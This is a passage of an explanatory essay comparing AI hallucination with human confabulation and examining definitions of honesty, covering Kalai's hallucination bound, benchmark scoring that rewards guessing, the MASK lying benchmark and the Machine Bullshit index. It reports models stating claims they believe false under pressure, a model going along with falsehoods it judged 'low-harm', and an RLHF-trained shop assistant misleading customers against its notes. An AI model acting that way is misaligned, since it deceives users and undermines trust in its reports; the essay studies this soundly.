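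$$\text{err} \geq 2\,\text{err}_{\text{test}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

Here $\text{err}$ is the probability that the model writes a falsehood, $\text{err}_{\text{test}}$ is its error rate on the test, and $|\mathcal{V}|$ is the number of valid statements. The last term, $\delta$, compares how often the model produces statements above the threshold with how often they occur in real text.

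Suppose the training text never mentions a certain person's birthday. Leaving out leap years, there is one true date and 364 false ones. A model with no clue gives each date a probability of 1/365. That is just below the threshold of 1/364, so it counts every date as false. It gets the false half of the test right and the true half wrong, for an error rate of 1/2. No date is above the threshold, so $\delta$ is 0, and the bound is

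$$\text{err} \geq 2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{1}{364} \approx 0.997$$

If the model names a date at random, it will in fact be wrong 364 times out of 365, which is also about 0.997.

The proof works the same way for less extreme cases. A falsehood above the threshold makes up only $1/(2|\mathcal{E}|)$ of the test, but the model writes it with a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, more than twice as much. If the model puts true statements below the threshold, it must still give the statements there about as much total probability as they have in real text. Few of those statements are true, so most of that probability goes to falsehoods.

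That last step requires $\delta$ to be small. Training tends to make it small, because a model that gave too much or too little probability to the statements above the threshold could predict text better by rescaling those probabilities. This is calibration in a limited sense, since it concerns the probabilities of texts rather than the confidence expressed in them. A model that always wrote "I don't know" would produce no falsehoods, but it would predict text very badly.

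### Facts that appear only once

Applying this to real training text requires knowing how many facts are missing from it. Alan Turing devised a way to estimate what a sample is missing. The share of observations in the sample that occur exactly once is roughly the chance that the next observation will be something new. A birdwatcher who has seen many species only once probably has many more to see.

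Kalai and Santosh Vempala applied this idea to language models in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). The 2025 paper extends their result to cover questions and training text that includes "I don't know". For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, it proves that with at least 99% probability

$$\text{err} \geq s - \delta - \frac{2}{m} - \frac{6\ln N + 35}{\sqrt{N}}$$

where $N$ is the number of training examples, $s$ is the number of facts that appear exactly once divided by $N$, and $m$ is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has (364 for birthdays). If 20% of birthday facts appear once, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to fabricate on at least 20% of them. The smaller terms matter when there is less data. Even with $\delta$ at zero, the guaranteed rate is about 8% for a million training examples and 18% for a hundred million. The bound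 also doesn't mean that the model gets wrong the very facts it saw once. Those facts serve to estimate how many it never saw.

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) found in controlled simulations that fabrication rose roughly in proportion to the share of facts seen once. They weakened this link by giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the total, which made the model less well calibrated and in some cases halved its rate of fabrication. Both results fit the theorem, under which a model can avoid errors by being less well calibrated.

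The bound explains GPT-4.1's marketing reference less well. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues note in the journal version of the argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), that publications tend to appear repeatedly, on web pages, in CVs and in other papers, so few should occur just once. Yet models often invent references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the model may be at fault here, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. Niimi's results support this, because only heavily cited references came out nearly verbatim. For references, the limit seems to be how much repetition a network needs, which the count of facts seen once doesn't measure.

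None of this has an obvious counterpart in patients who confabulate. HW had lived through the thirty years of marriage that he left out, whereas Kalai's birthday may never have appeared in DeepSeek-V3's training data. Healthy people don't know most birthdays either, but they say so. Further training could teach a model to do the same, which is why OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* rejects the claim that fabrication is inevitable. The theorem applies to base models, so something else must explain why models still fabricate after further training.

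### When a guess is worth making

Kalai and colleagues blame benchmarks, the standard sets of questions that developers use partly to choose between versions of a model. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 10% chance of being right, guessing earns it 0.1 points on average, while saying "I don't know" earns it none. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gives only a little.

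A model that guesses can outrank a more reliable one. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini scores slightly higher than GPT-5-mini because it answers almost every question, though more than three quarters of its answers are wrong. GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often declines to answer.

The remedy is an old one from school exams, which is to take points away for wrong answers. If an error costs $\lambda$ points and the model has probability $p$ of being right, it can expect

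$$p - (1 - p)\lambda$$

points from answering. This is above zero only when $p > \lambda/(1+\lambda)$. To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence $t$, the examiner sets

$$\lambda = \frac{t}{1-t}$$

For a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points. A model that is 60% sure then expects $0.6 - 0.4 \times 3 = -0.6$ points and should say that it doesn't know. A model that is 80% sure expects $0.8 - 0.2 \times 3 = 0.2$ points and should answer. Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to state such a rule in each question, so that a model can guess only when guessing is harmless.

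Kalai and colleagues tried this on SimpleQA with four leading models from late 2025 and a simple safeguard. Each model answered every question twice and declined to answer if its two answers disagreed. The table shows the average score per question without the safeguard and then with it.

| | Errors cost nothing | Errors cost 1 point, model not told | Errors cost 1 point, model told |
|---|---|---|---|
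| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

Under ordinary scoring, the safeguard lowered every model's score, so a developer who wanted a high score would leave it out. When errors lost a point, it raised every score, whether or not the question mentioned the penalty. The penalty itself seems to be the main reason caution improved scores. Telling the models about the penalty did help them without the safeguard, especially GPT-5 and Grok 4. Kalai and colleagues also report that the safeguard helped when they told the models that errors carried no penalty, but in that case they changed it so that the model picked the better of its two answers instead of declining.

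### Tests of the explanation

Models don't respond to a stated penalty for wrong answers as a well-informed exam candidate would. When Kalai and colleagues raised the penalty to 3 or 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by never answering. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) tested eleven models on 1,273 medical questions under five penalty conditions. None of the models ever declined to answer, although between 6% and 36% of their answers were wrong. On harder, graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o declined 4.91% of the time with no penalty and 20.76% with a penalty of 100, at which answering improves the expected score only if the model is more than 99% sure.

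A student who knew the rules would have left more blanks. In this respect the models look more like HW, who didn't think he was guessing. But the models may have estimated their chances fairly well and answered anyway, because earlier training had rewarded answering so heavily. Their scores are consistent with both explanations.

Changing the reward during training changes a model's behaviour, though not always as intended. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), a small model, Qwen-3-4B, received 0.3 points for answering "I don't know" to medical multiple-choice questions. Its wrong answers fell from 32.5% to 10.3%, and it declined 41.0% of the questions. The same reward led a smaller model, Granite-3.3-2B, to decline every question. The method failed on open-ended questions because the models said "I don't know" so rarely that the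 training had almost nothing to reinforce.

*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) helps to explain such all-or-nothing results. The outcome depended on whether the model became accurate enough to benefit from answering before it learned to decline. At the start, 70.1% of its answers to school mathematics problems were right, so by the formula above a penalty of about 2.34 would make answering and declining equally good. With a penalty 25% higher, the model needed 75% accuracy. It passed that level within 40 training steps and went on answering 94% of the time. With a penalty four times the break-even value, it needed about 90% accuracy but reached only 77% or 80%, and it soon stopped answering in training.

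*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that a fixed penalty also teaches only one level of caution. The paper instead trains models for explicit confidence targets, which is closer to what Kalai and colleagues proposed.

These experiments show that rewards affect how often a model fabricates, but not how much of the fabrication in everyday use comes from rewards rather than ignorance. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) makes this criticism of Kalai and colleagues, who name both causes but don't separate them by experiment. It proposes comparing questions about obscure but real papers with questions that have no answer. A model is about equally unable to answer either kind, but an honest reply would differ between them. A difference in the model's behaviour would therefore be hard to explain by ignorance alone.

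Kalai and colleagues themselves liken models to students who bluff in exams. A bluffing student knows that the answer is a guess, but the paper's mathematics doesn't show that a model knows when it is guessing. Rewarding guesses can make a system guess more often whether or not it can tell a guess from a memory. The scoring argument therefore explains why developers end up with models that guess, but not whether those models are more like the student or more like HW.

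### What a useful comparison would predict

If "confabulation" is to be more than a label, research on patients should help predict when models fail and what reduces those failures, or research on models should do the same for patients. The predictions have to be fairly specific. Almost any source is less reliable when the question is vague, including a library catalogue, so finding that both people and models answer vague questions less accurately would be little evidence for the comparison.

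The more specific predictions have fared poorly so far. Many confabulating patients say "I don't know" when asked what they did on a random date decades ago, whereas DeepSeek-V3 invented birthdays after being told not to guess. Feedback helped Triviño's patients but did not raise the average accuracy of Ranjan's models. These comparisons are rough because nobody gave the patients and the models the same task.

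A Slovenian project aims to compare confabulation in AI more directly with human cognition, from physiological, neurocognitive and philosophical perspectives. According to the project register of ARIS, Slovenia's research agency, the computer scientist Gregor Strle leads the project, which involves two faculties of the University of Ljubljana and the Postgraduate School ZRC SAZU.

In *Human Annotation and Evaluation of Confabulations in Large Language Models*, Česnik, Kapelj and Vidmar tested only a language model, Llama 3.1 8B, using prompts designed to make it confabulate, such as questions with false premises or demands for precise details. Three cognitive science students judged the 608 responses and classed 359 (59.05%) as confabulatory. The students agreed moderately well, with agreement scores of 0.605 for a single judge and 0.821 for the three combined, where 1 is perfect. The model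 confabulated less when the prompt included earlier conversation, and the difference was clearest for false premises and gaps in knowledge.

The 59% figure is weak evidence about ordinary use because the prompts were meant to cause errors. The students also counted any unsupported or misleading content presented as fact, a much broader test than the clinical one. The study had no human participants, so it can't show whether earlier conversation would help people in the same way.

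Šardi and Repovš (2025), in *Development and Validation of a Paradigm for Eliciting Confabulation in Humans*, propose an experiment that would test both people and language models. They plan to adapt the word-list method to long-term memory, giving people ambiguous or misleading cues and recording accuracy and reaction times. Language models would get parallel tasks, and the researchers expect them to confabulate more when prompts are vague. That result alone would be weak evidence of a shared failure, for the same reason as with the library catalogue. The evidence would be stronger if the cues that misled people most also misled models most, or if a warning reduced both groups' errors by a similar amount.

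## Honesty as saying what one believes

Neurologists can disagree about why HW confabulated and still agree that he wasn't lying. If being honest means saying what you believe, HW was honest when he said he had been married for four months, and a person can be honest while getting nearly everything wrong. Some AI researchers use this definition to separate models that deceive people from models that are merely mistaken. The definition works fairly well when a model has a settled answer to a question, but less well for GPT-4.1's marketing reference, because it isn't clear that the model believed anything about that paper.

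### What makes a statement a lie

The philosopher James Mahon, in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, gives the traditional definition of lying as stating something you believe to be false, intending someone else to accept it as true. The definition depends on the speaker's belief, not on whether the statement is true. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story "The Wall", a prisoner tells his guards that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He believes the comrade is somewhere else, but the comrade has since moved to the cemetery, and the guards find him there. By this definition the prisoner lied, although what he said was true.

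HW's case is the reverse, since what he said was false but he believed it. He presumably wanted to be believed, as any sincere speaker does, but he wasn't trying to convince the interviewer of something he thought false. Strictly speaking, then, Moscovitch's phrase "honest lying" contradicts itself. It describes how such an account sounds to a listener who knows the facts.

Not every patient counts as honest under this definition. A patient who describes Princess Lolita to avoid admitting ignorance may half know that he is making her up, in which case he is bluffing. Clinicians can only infer whether he believes what he says.

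An honest person can still be at fault for believing something carelessly, but the philosopher Lisa Bortolotti argues that people who confabulate about their choices often aren't at fault. In *Stranger than Fiction* she considers people like the stocking shoppers, who may be right about which pair they prefer and wrong only about why. They don't know the real cause and don't notice the gap, so they are in no position to say "I don't know". Giving some explanation also helps them see themselves as competent and coherent.

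Bortolotti calls a badly supported belief "epistemically innocent" if it brings a real benefit to the person's knowledge or understanding that no better belief available to them could have brought. This is a limited defence, and she accepts that one ill-founded explanation often leads to others, as in the shifts of opinion after choice-blindness experiments.

The defence is hard to extend to the invented marketing reference. As far as anyone knows, inventing it didn't improve GPT-4.1's view of itself, and the reference would mislead anyone who wanted to read the paper. Niimi's model could also have left fields blank. The shoppers were excused because they couldn't tell they were ignorant, and a model could be excused only on the same grounds.

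### How to catch a model lying

To find out whether a model is lying, researchers need evidence of what it believes besides the suspect statement. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) get this evidence by asking the model the same thing when it has no reason to answer falsely. They treat the answer as the model's belief if it stays the same and fits the model's answers to related questions. They acknowledge that people dispute whether models believe things in the human sense.

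Each of the benchmark's 1,500 examples concerns a checkable fact, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%). The researchers first ask the model about the fact in neutral terms, three separate times. For yes-or-no questions, they also ask two related questions. If the answers conflict, they record that the model has no belief.

The researchers then give the model a prompt that pressures it to say something else, such as a request to continue a draft that already contains a falsehood or to write disinformation. In some examples, the developer's instructions privately supply the facts and encourage the model to tell the user a different story. For these examples, the researchers skip the neutral questions and assume the model knows what it has just been told.

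A second language model reads all the answers and identifies what the first model claims in each one. A statement made under pressure counts as a lie if it contradicts the first model's belief and as honest if it matches. An evasive reply counts as neither. Accuracy is measured separately, by comparing the belief with the truth. A model that believed the poverty rate was 3% and still said so under pressure would be honest but inaccurate, much like HW.

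Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand, and their labels matched the automatic verdict 86.4% of the time. After GPT-4o had answered under pressure, they also asked it whether its answer had been true, in a way meant to remove the pressure. Its replies matched the benchmark's verdict in 83.6% of the clear cases, which the researchers take as a sign that the model recognizes its own lies. But GPT-4o could have given the same replies by rereading its earlier answer and checking it against what it would normally say, so the result doesn't show that it recognized the falsehood while writing it.

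MASK examines a model's intentions less closely than its beliefs. It doesn't test whether the model intends anyone to accept a false statement. The researchers assume this by choosing scenarios where the output could plausibly deceive someone. A person who asks for disinformation isn't deceived when they receive it, though later readers may be. It's debatable whether even a human ghostwriter who supplies it has lied or only helped someone else to lie. MASK still shows that a model will contradict the answer it gives to a neutral question, which is worth knowing even if not every case is a lie.

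### Who scores well

The table shows results for five of the models in the study. The "Neither" column includes evasive replies and cases where the model had no consistent belief.

| | Honest | Lied | Neither | Honesty score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6% | 26.6% | 25.8% | 73.4% | 82.2% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 21.6% | 28.0% | 50.4% | 72.0% | 72.1% |
| GPT-4o | 21.8% | 44.5% | 33.7% | 55.5% | 78.6% |
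| Grok 2 | 14.2% | 63.0% | 22.8% | 37.0% | 72.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9% | 13.1% | 73.0% | 86.9% | 23.0% |

None of the models Ren and colleagues tested was openly honest even half the time. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.87, where 1 is a perfect match) but also tended to have lower honesty scores (−0.60).

But the honesty score is simply

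$$\text{honesty score} = 1 - P(\text{lie})$$

so a model gets full credit whenever it has no consistent belief. That is how Llama 3.2 1B, a tiny model that was accurate on fewer than a quarter of the questions, earned the best honesty score in the whole study. *Smarter Models Lie Less*, a forum post, makes this objection, and Scale Labs' *MASK*, the benchmark's public leaderboard, openly acknowledges the effect. According to *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*, the standard scoring also counts a missing belief as an inaccuracy. Confusion therefore raises one score and lowers the other, which must account for some of the contrast between large and small models.

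A reader commenting on the team's forum post, *The MASK Benchmark*, suggested scoring models by honest answers as a share of honest answers and lies only. By that measure, using the figures in the table, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores higher than Llama 3.2 1B, at about 64% to 51%.

Ren and colleagues replied that they had tried something similar, leaving out cases with no belief but keeping evasive replies. The link between computing power and dishonesty weakened but didn't disappear.

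Later models complicate that link. *Smarter Models Lie Less* found that models with higher MASK scores also tended to do better on two of three general ability tests, with correlations of about 0.5. The replication tested seven newer models, and most followed the old downward trend, but two were far more honest than it predicted. The top score on the leaderboard is now 96.28%. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that this model did better than any other Claude model tested on nearly every honesty measure.

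Progress hasn't been steady, though. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, released that September, reports a lower honesty rate than for other Claude models since Mythos Preview. The model more often wrote that the moon landing was faked or that aliens built the pyramids when developer instructions pushed it to. In its written reasoning, it identified these claims as false but went along with them, partly because it judged them "low-harm". Making claims it had identified as false is much closer to lying than anything HW did.

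Anthropic measures guessing with a different test, in which the model answers factual questions without looking anything up and can decline to answer. Mythos 5.1 declined less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. An invented reference would count against a model on this test but might not affect its MASK score.

### When there is no belief to state

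DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday in three attempts. By MASK's rule, the model has no belief about the date, so it can't lie about it. That seems right, but if honesty means saying what one believes, the model wasn't being honest either, because it had no belief to report.

Repeating a question is also an imperfect way to identify a belief. If the program always picks the top-scoring token, a model will normally give the same birthday every time, even if it is guessing. Related questions are a better check, but MASK uses them only for yes-or-no questions, and they can be too strict a test for people. A judge who heard the ages of HW's children but not the adoption story might well decide that he had no consistent belief about his marriage, even though he plainly did.

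A model may form a belief as it answers, just as a patient can sincerely believe one story today and another tomorrow. Shkolnikov's experiment gives this idea some support, because models almost always stuck to a randomly sampled choice once it was in the conversation. But the choice became stable only after the program had sampled it. If a birthday answer works the same way, the statement produces the belief, so it can't have been an honest report of that belief.

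Other philosophers relax the first condition for lying. Thomas Carson has considered a version that requires only that the speaker not believe the statement to be true. DeepSeek-V3's lack of a belief would then no longer excuse it, although what it intended would still be in question. One could also treat a model's probabilities as degrees of belief about when someone was born, but this needs further argument, because they measure how likely each date is to come next in the text. On this view, a model that gives each date a probability of 1/365 would be nearly certain that whichever date it names is wrong.

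*The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a set of research priorities drawn up with more than 100 conference participants, says that researchers can sometimes look inside a model and determine what it assesses as true. In those cases, the paper calls the model dishonest if it states something it assesses as false, and incompetent if it states a falsehood it assesses as true. It calls honesty "operationally undefined" where researchers can't tell what, if anything, the model assesses as true. Better tools might settle some of these cases by revealing a belief the model already had. They wouldn't help with a birthday the model never learned, if it has no belief about the date.

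### The reference as a claim to know

GPT-4.1's marketing reference isn't a lie on the traditional definition. Nothing suggests that the model believed the paper didn't exist. Invented references rarely recur when someone repeats the request, so the model probably had no stable belief about whether the paper existed.

People don't normally give a volume, an issue and page numbers for a reference unless they have looked them up. The philosopher G. E. Moore observed that by asserting something you imply that you know it, which is why "It's raining, but I don't know that it is" sounds odd. A person who made up a reference would mislead the reader by implying knowledge they didn't have, even if a paper by that name turned out to exist. They might not have lied, because they never said "I know this", but few people would call them honest.

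So perhaps the model misstated a second belief, about what it knew. Researchers could adapt MASK's method to test this by asking a model neutrally, several times, whether it knows the full reference for a paper, and then asking for the reference. A model that consistently said no and then supplied one would be contradicting itself. Niimi's instruction about blank fields came close to testing this, but the model may have failed to follow it either because it ignored its uncertainty or because it had none to report.

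A defender of the model can reply that the charge of dishonesty works only if the model has a belief about what it knows. HW mistakenly believed that he remembered his marriage, so he was honest about both the marriage and his own memory. A student who bluffs in an exam knows that he doesn't know the answer and hides this. If GPT-4.1 had no belief about whether it knew the reference, then unlike HW and the student, it had no belief about its own knowledge to misstate.

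Anthropic's definition of honesty, as *Honesty & Hallucinations* summarizes it, avoids this problem by including calibration, which means expressing appropriate uncertainty and not guessing when confidence is low. By that standard, giving the reference is a failure of honesty even if the model believed nothing about it. But calibration requires more than sincerity, which brings the definition closer to accounts based on care for the truth or on whether others can rely on what a speaker says.

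Finding a sign of uncertainty inside the model wouldn't show that it had misstated a belief either. Nobody calls P.S. a liar for talking about the chicken shed, although his silent right hemisphere had seen the snow scene. A model might likewise carry a signal that a reference is invented but be unable to use it when writing the answer. Researchers would have to show that the model could use the signal and presented the reference as fact anyway.

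## Honesty as care for the truth or as grounds for trust

GPT-4.1's marketing reference probably wasn't a lie. But if a colleague kept giving you references like that one, you would stop trusting them long before you worked out what they believed. Some philosophers conclude that honesty requires more than sincerity. They disagree about whether the other requirement is caring about the truth or giving listeners good reason to trust you.

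### Sincerity and Accuracy

In *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), the philosopher Bernard Williams paired two virtues. Sincerity means saying what you believe, and Accuracy means taking trouble to get your beliefs right. Both matter because people depend on each other for information they can't get themselves. For example, a village that posts a lookout on a hill needs the lookout to watch carefully and then report what they saw. A lookout who sincerely reports what they believe without having looked is about as unhelpful to the village as one who lies.

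HW was sincere about his four-month marriage. It is harder to say whether he failed at Accuracy, which for Williams requires effort and resisting wishful thinking, but not always being right. HW's injury had damaged the checking he would have needed to do better. Accuracy is hard to judge in a language model for a different reason. GPT-4.1 couldn't look up the marketing paper because people had chosen to run it without web search, so any carelessness may have been theirs.

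*Notes on Honesty* describes a similar idea from Chase Wrenn, for whom truthfulness mainly means valuing the truth and wanting to know it, even when an illusion would be more comfortable. Many people doubt that a language model values the truth or wants to know it, and one group of philosophers has based its diagnosis of these models on that doubt.

### Indifference to truth

In his 1986 essay "On Bullshit", Harry Frankfurt distinguished bullshit from lying. A liar has to keep track of the truth to hide it, whereas a bullshitter doesn't care what the truth is. A job applicant, for example, might praise a company's bold strategy without having read a word about it. Some of the praise may be accurate, but the applicant would have said it whether or not it was. Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* quotes a passage in which Frankfurt writes that a bullshitter may not intend to deceive anyone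 about the facts, or about what he takes the facts to be, but always hides "his enterprise", meaning what he is really up to.

In *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) apply this to chatbots. They argue that a program like ChatGPT can't be concerned with truth, and that its designers built it to produce text that looks like statements of fact. They conclude that its output is bullshit, and that "lying" and "hallucinating" are both the wrong words for it. In *Distinction Between Soft Bullshit and Hard Bullshit*, a short audio explanation, Humphries defines soft bullshit as anything a speaker produces without regard for the truth. Hard bullshit also requires an attempt to deceive the audience about what the speaker is doing. The argument that ChatGPT can't be concerned with truth supports only the soft kind, since such a program may not be trying to deceive anyone either.

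If the argument works, it applies to the Swin Transformer reference as much as to the invented one, because the same program wrote both in the same way. Hicks and colleagues could accept that, since bullshit can happen to be true. But then calling both references bullshit doesn't help a reader decide which one to doubt.

The phrase "without regard for the truth" also conflates not caring about the truth with saying things that don't depend on it. A thermometer doesn't care about the temperature, but its reading depends on it. The references in Niimi's test likewise depended on the facts, at least where the training text had repeated them often enough. It may be impossible to settle whether a model cares about truth, but researchers can measure whether its statements depend on what it has been told or on what it treats as likely.

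Bullshit and confabulation are also competing descriptions. HW was badly wrong about his marriage, but there is no sign that he was indifferent to the truth about it.

### The Bullshit Index

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, tried to turn Frankfurt's idea into a number. They don't ask whether a model has beliefs in the full human sense. They put a statement to the model as a multiple-choice question and take the probability $p$ that it gives to "true" as its working belief. They then record what the model tells a user, with $y = 1$ if it claims that the statement is true and $y = 0$ if it claims that it is false. The Bullshit Index is

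$$\text{BI} = 1 - |r|, \qquad r = \frac{\mu_1 - \mu_0}{\sigma_p}\sqrt{q(1-q)}$$

Here $\mu_1$ is the average belief for statements the model claimed were true, $\mu_0$ is the average for those it claimed were false, $\sigma_p$ is the spread of all beliefs, and $q$ is the share of "true" claims. The correlation $r$ is near 1 when claims follow beliefs and near −1 when the model consistently claims the opposite of what it believes. The index is near 0 in both cases, because a consistent liar pays as much attention to the truth as a sincere speaker does. An index near 1 means that claims are almost unrelated to beliefs.

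Their main experiment used a simulated online shop. A customer who could see the prices of three products asked the assistant which had a certain feature, such as an OLED screen. The assistant had private notes about the products. For the cheapest one, the researchers varied whether the notes said it had the feature, said it lacked the feature, or left this unclear. They tested two small Llama models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which here meant training the models for the customer's immediate satisfaction. The table shows how often Llama 3 8B told the customer that the cheapest product had the feature.

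| What the notes said | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing either way | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The index rose by 0.285. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had become less committed to reporting the truth, not more confused about it. The last row is the best evidence for this. The notes were in the context, and the model could evidently read them, because before training it contradicted them only about one time in eight. After training, it told two customers in three that the product had a feature that was absent according to the notes.

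So does the index measure indifference, or only poor calibration? It never compares beliefs with facts, so someone like HW, who says what he wrongly believes, would have a low score. To that extent it measures what Liang and colleagues want it to. But it also takes no account of how firmly a model puts its claims. Suppose a model gives five statements a probability of 0.6 and another five a probability of 0.4, and then flatly asserts the first five and flatly denies the rest. The spread $\sigma_p$ is 0.1 and $q$ is 0.5, so

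$$r = \frac{0.6 - 0.4}{0.1} \times 0.5 = 1$$

and the index is 0, a perfect score for a model that is stating near coin-flips as facts. DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, describes a similar gap. A model that is 70% sure of each of 50 trivia answers and gets 35 of them right is perfectly calibrated. If it phrases every answer as "The answer is X", its users will still be misled 30% of the time.

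A high index needn't mean indifference either. In a second test, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.952 and GPT-4o scored 0.987, which Liang and colleagues describe as substantial indifference to truth. But every scenario in that test involved bad news to disclose, such as an investment fund's high risks. A perfectly honest assistant would disclose the bad news every time, so its claims wouldn't vary and no correlation could be calculated. The researchers warn that the scores were too close to the maximum to show differences between prompts, but the narrow choice of scenarios is a bigger problem. One of the published figures must also be a misprint, since the correlation of −0.48 printed for GPT-4o-mini would give an index of 0.52. The shop experiment is good evidence that training for quick approval made two small, now dated models indifferent to the contents of their notes, but the GPT-4o models' scores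 add very little to that evidence.

### Truthfulness as the standard

In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) propose holding AI to a standard of truthfulness, which doesn't depend on what a model believes or cares about. They call an AI truthful if it states only what is true, and honest if it states only what it believes. People have laws against perjury, fraud and defamation, and Evans and colleagues think the differences between AI and people allow more precise standards for machines. One practical advantage of truthfulness is that anyone can check a reference in a library catalogue, while there is no agreed way to check what a model believes.

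One of their two worries about honesty as the target is what they call strategic delusion. If developers penalize a system for saying what it doesn't believe, and the system would benefit from saying something false, it has an incentive to start believing the falsehood. A sales assistant that gains from calling a risky fund safe could comply by coming to believe that the fund is safe.

They also worry about negligent falsehoods, which are false statements that a system should have been able to recognize as likely to be false. The marketing reference looks like one. Naser's classifier and repeated requests can both expose many such references, so recognizing the risk was feasible. The reference can be negligent even if GPT-4.1 believed nothing about the paper, so this standard avoids the difficulty that defeats the belief-based definition and the MASK benchmark.

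The philosopher N. G. Laskowski thinks honesty is the better target, provided it means more than stating one's beliefs. Laskowski's chapter "Honest AI" answers Evans and colleagues and argues that honest AI should live up to what people can expect of it, according to *Book Chapter*, a summary by the research group MINT. Stairs (2024), in *Honesty and Trust*, reports one of Laskowski's examples, a chatbot that says only true things to win someone's trust for a cybercrime.

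People often mislead each other with true statements. In a well-known example from the linguists Linda Coleman and Paul Kay, Mary's new boyfriend asks whether she has seen her ex, Valentino, that week. She replies that Valentino has been sick with mononucleosis for the past two weeks. That is true, but she went on a date with him the night before.

Liang and colleagues found something similar in their shop. Misleading customers with true statements harmed their decisions nearly twice as much after the training as before, and more than any other form of bullshit the researchers measured. The measurement is rough, because an AI judge labelled the replies and human raters barely agreed with each other about such labels. Extending the truthfulness standard to forbid misleading truths would require an examiner to work out what listeners are likely to infer, which would move the standard a long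 way towards an account based on trust.

### Rules that listeners count on

Laskowski developed such an account with Nathan Howard in "Honesty and Bad Faith". As the University of Maryland's *Nick in Political Philosophy* (2026) summarizes it, dishonesty is more like cheating at a game than like lying. Making statements is an activity with rules, one of which is that you believe what you state. If people generally ignored that rule, nobody could take anyone's word for anything. The rules entitle a listener to trust a speaker to some degree, and an honest speaker lives up to that trust.

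Stairs illustrates this with Fran, who has a bad migraine when an acquaintance in the grocery store asks how she is. She says "Fine". That isn't true, but the customs of small talk don't entitle the acquaintance to an account of her health, so she hasn't betrayed any trust. Poker players are allowed to bluff for much the same reason, although they aren't allowed to stack the deck.

*Honesty and Its Limits* (Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward, 2026) keeps the link with trust but changes the definition, so that an act is honest towards someone to the extent that it gives that person objective reasons to trust the speaker to cooperate in whatever they are doing together. A reason is objective if a fully informed and well-meaning bystander would take it into account when advising the listener. A swindler who wins your confidence therefore doesn't count as honest just because you trust him.

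This version allows for degrees of honesty. It also covers honesty beyond what anyone could demand, as when a businessman points out that a draft contract gives him 17% of his partner's profits instead of the agreed 16%. More importantly for machines, it allows for dishonesty that is nobody's fault. Howard and Laskowski count an act as dishonest only if the person is culpable for breaking the rules, so on their account a system that can't help presenting its inventions as facts would not be dishonest. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues aren't entirely consistent about negligence, though. They define dishonesty in speech as an intentional failure to cooperate, but later call negligent falsehoods dishonest.

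They use the philosopher Paul Grice's rules of conversation to explain what cooperation in speech requires. A cooperative speaker says what they believe and have evidence for, gives as much information as the listener needs, stays relevant and is clear. Sincerity covers only a small part of this. In a story they take from Williams, St Athanasius is rowing down a river when his persecutors, rowing the other way, ask him where the traitor Athanasius is. He answers "Not far away" and rows past them. He believes what he says and has excellent evidence for it, but he tells his persecutors much less than they need.

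Nejati-Mehr and colleagues add their own rule, which they call Consideration. Under this rule, you shouldn't assert something if you have reason to think that your listener, given what they have at stake, wouldn't rely on it if they knew your evidence. In their example, Norma has seen the weather report and reasonably believes that it won't rain. If Bob is deciding whether to take an umbrella on a short walk, she can tell him it won't rain. If he is planning a hike that would be dangerous in the rain, she should hedge, even though her belief is just as well supported.

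The relevant evidence includes what speakers know about their own habits of mind. Suze wants her friend Jeremy to be happy, so when he plays her his music, she notices only what is good about it and sincerely concludes that it is great. She knows she is sometimes sycophantic and often can't tell when. If Jeremy is about to take the music to a producer, then by this rule Suze shouldn't just tell him it is great.

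Suze is the closest human match for a system that can't tell recall from reconstruction. She knows that some of her opinions are worthless but not which ones, and she violates Consideration only because she has that general knowledge. The rule depends on what speakers have reason to think about their evidence and their listeners, not on how good the evidence is. A general who passes on an oracle's prediction of victory is honest by this rule if she believes that her king trusts oracles too, however bad the oracle. A system that knew nothing about its own errors might also count as honest. That exception hardly applies to current models, because their training text contains a lot of writing about how language models invent references.

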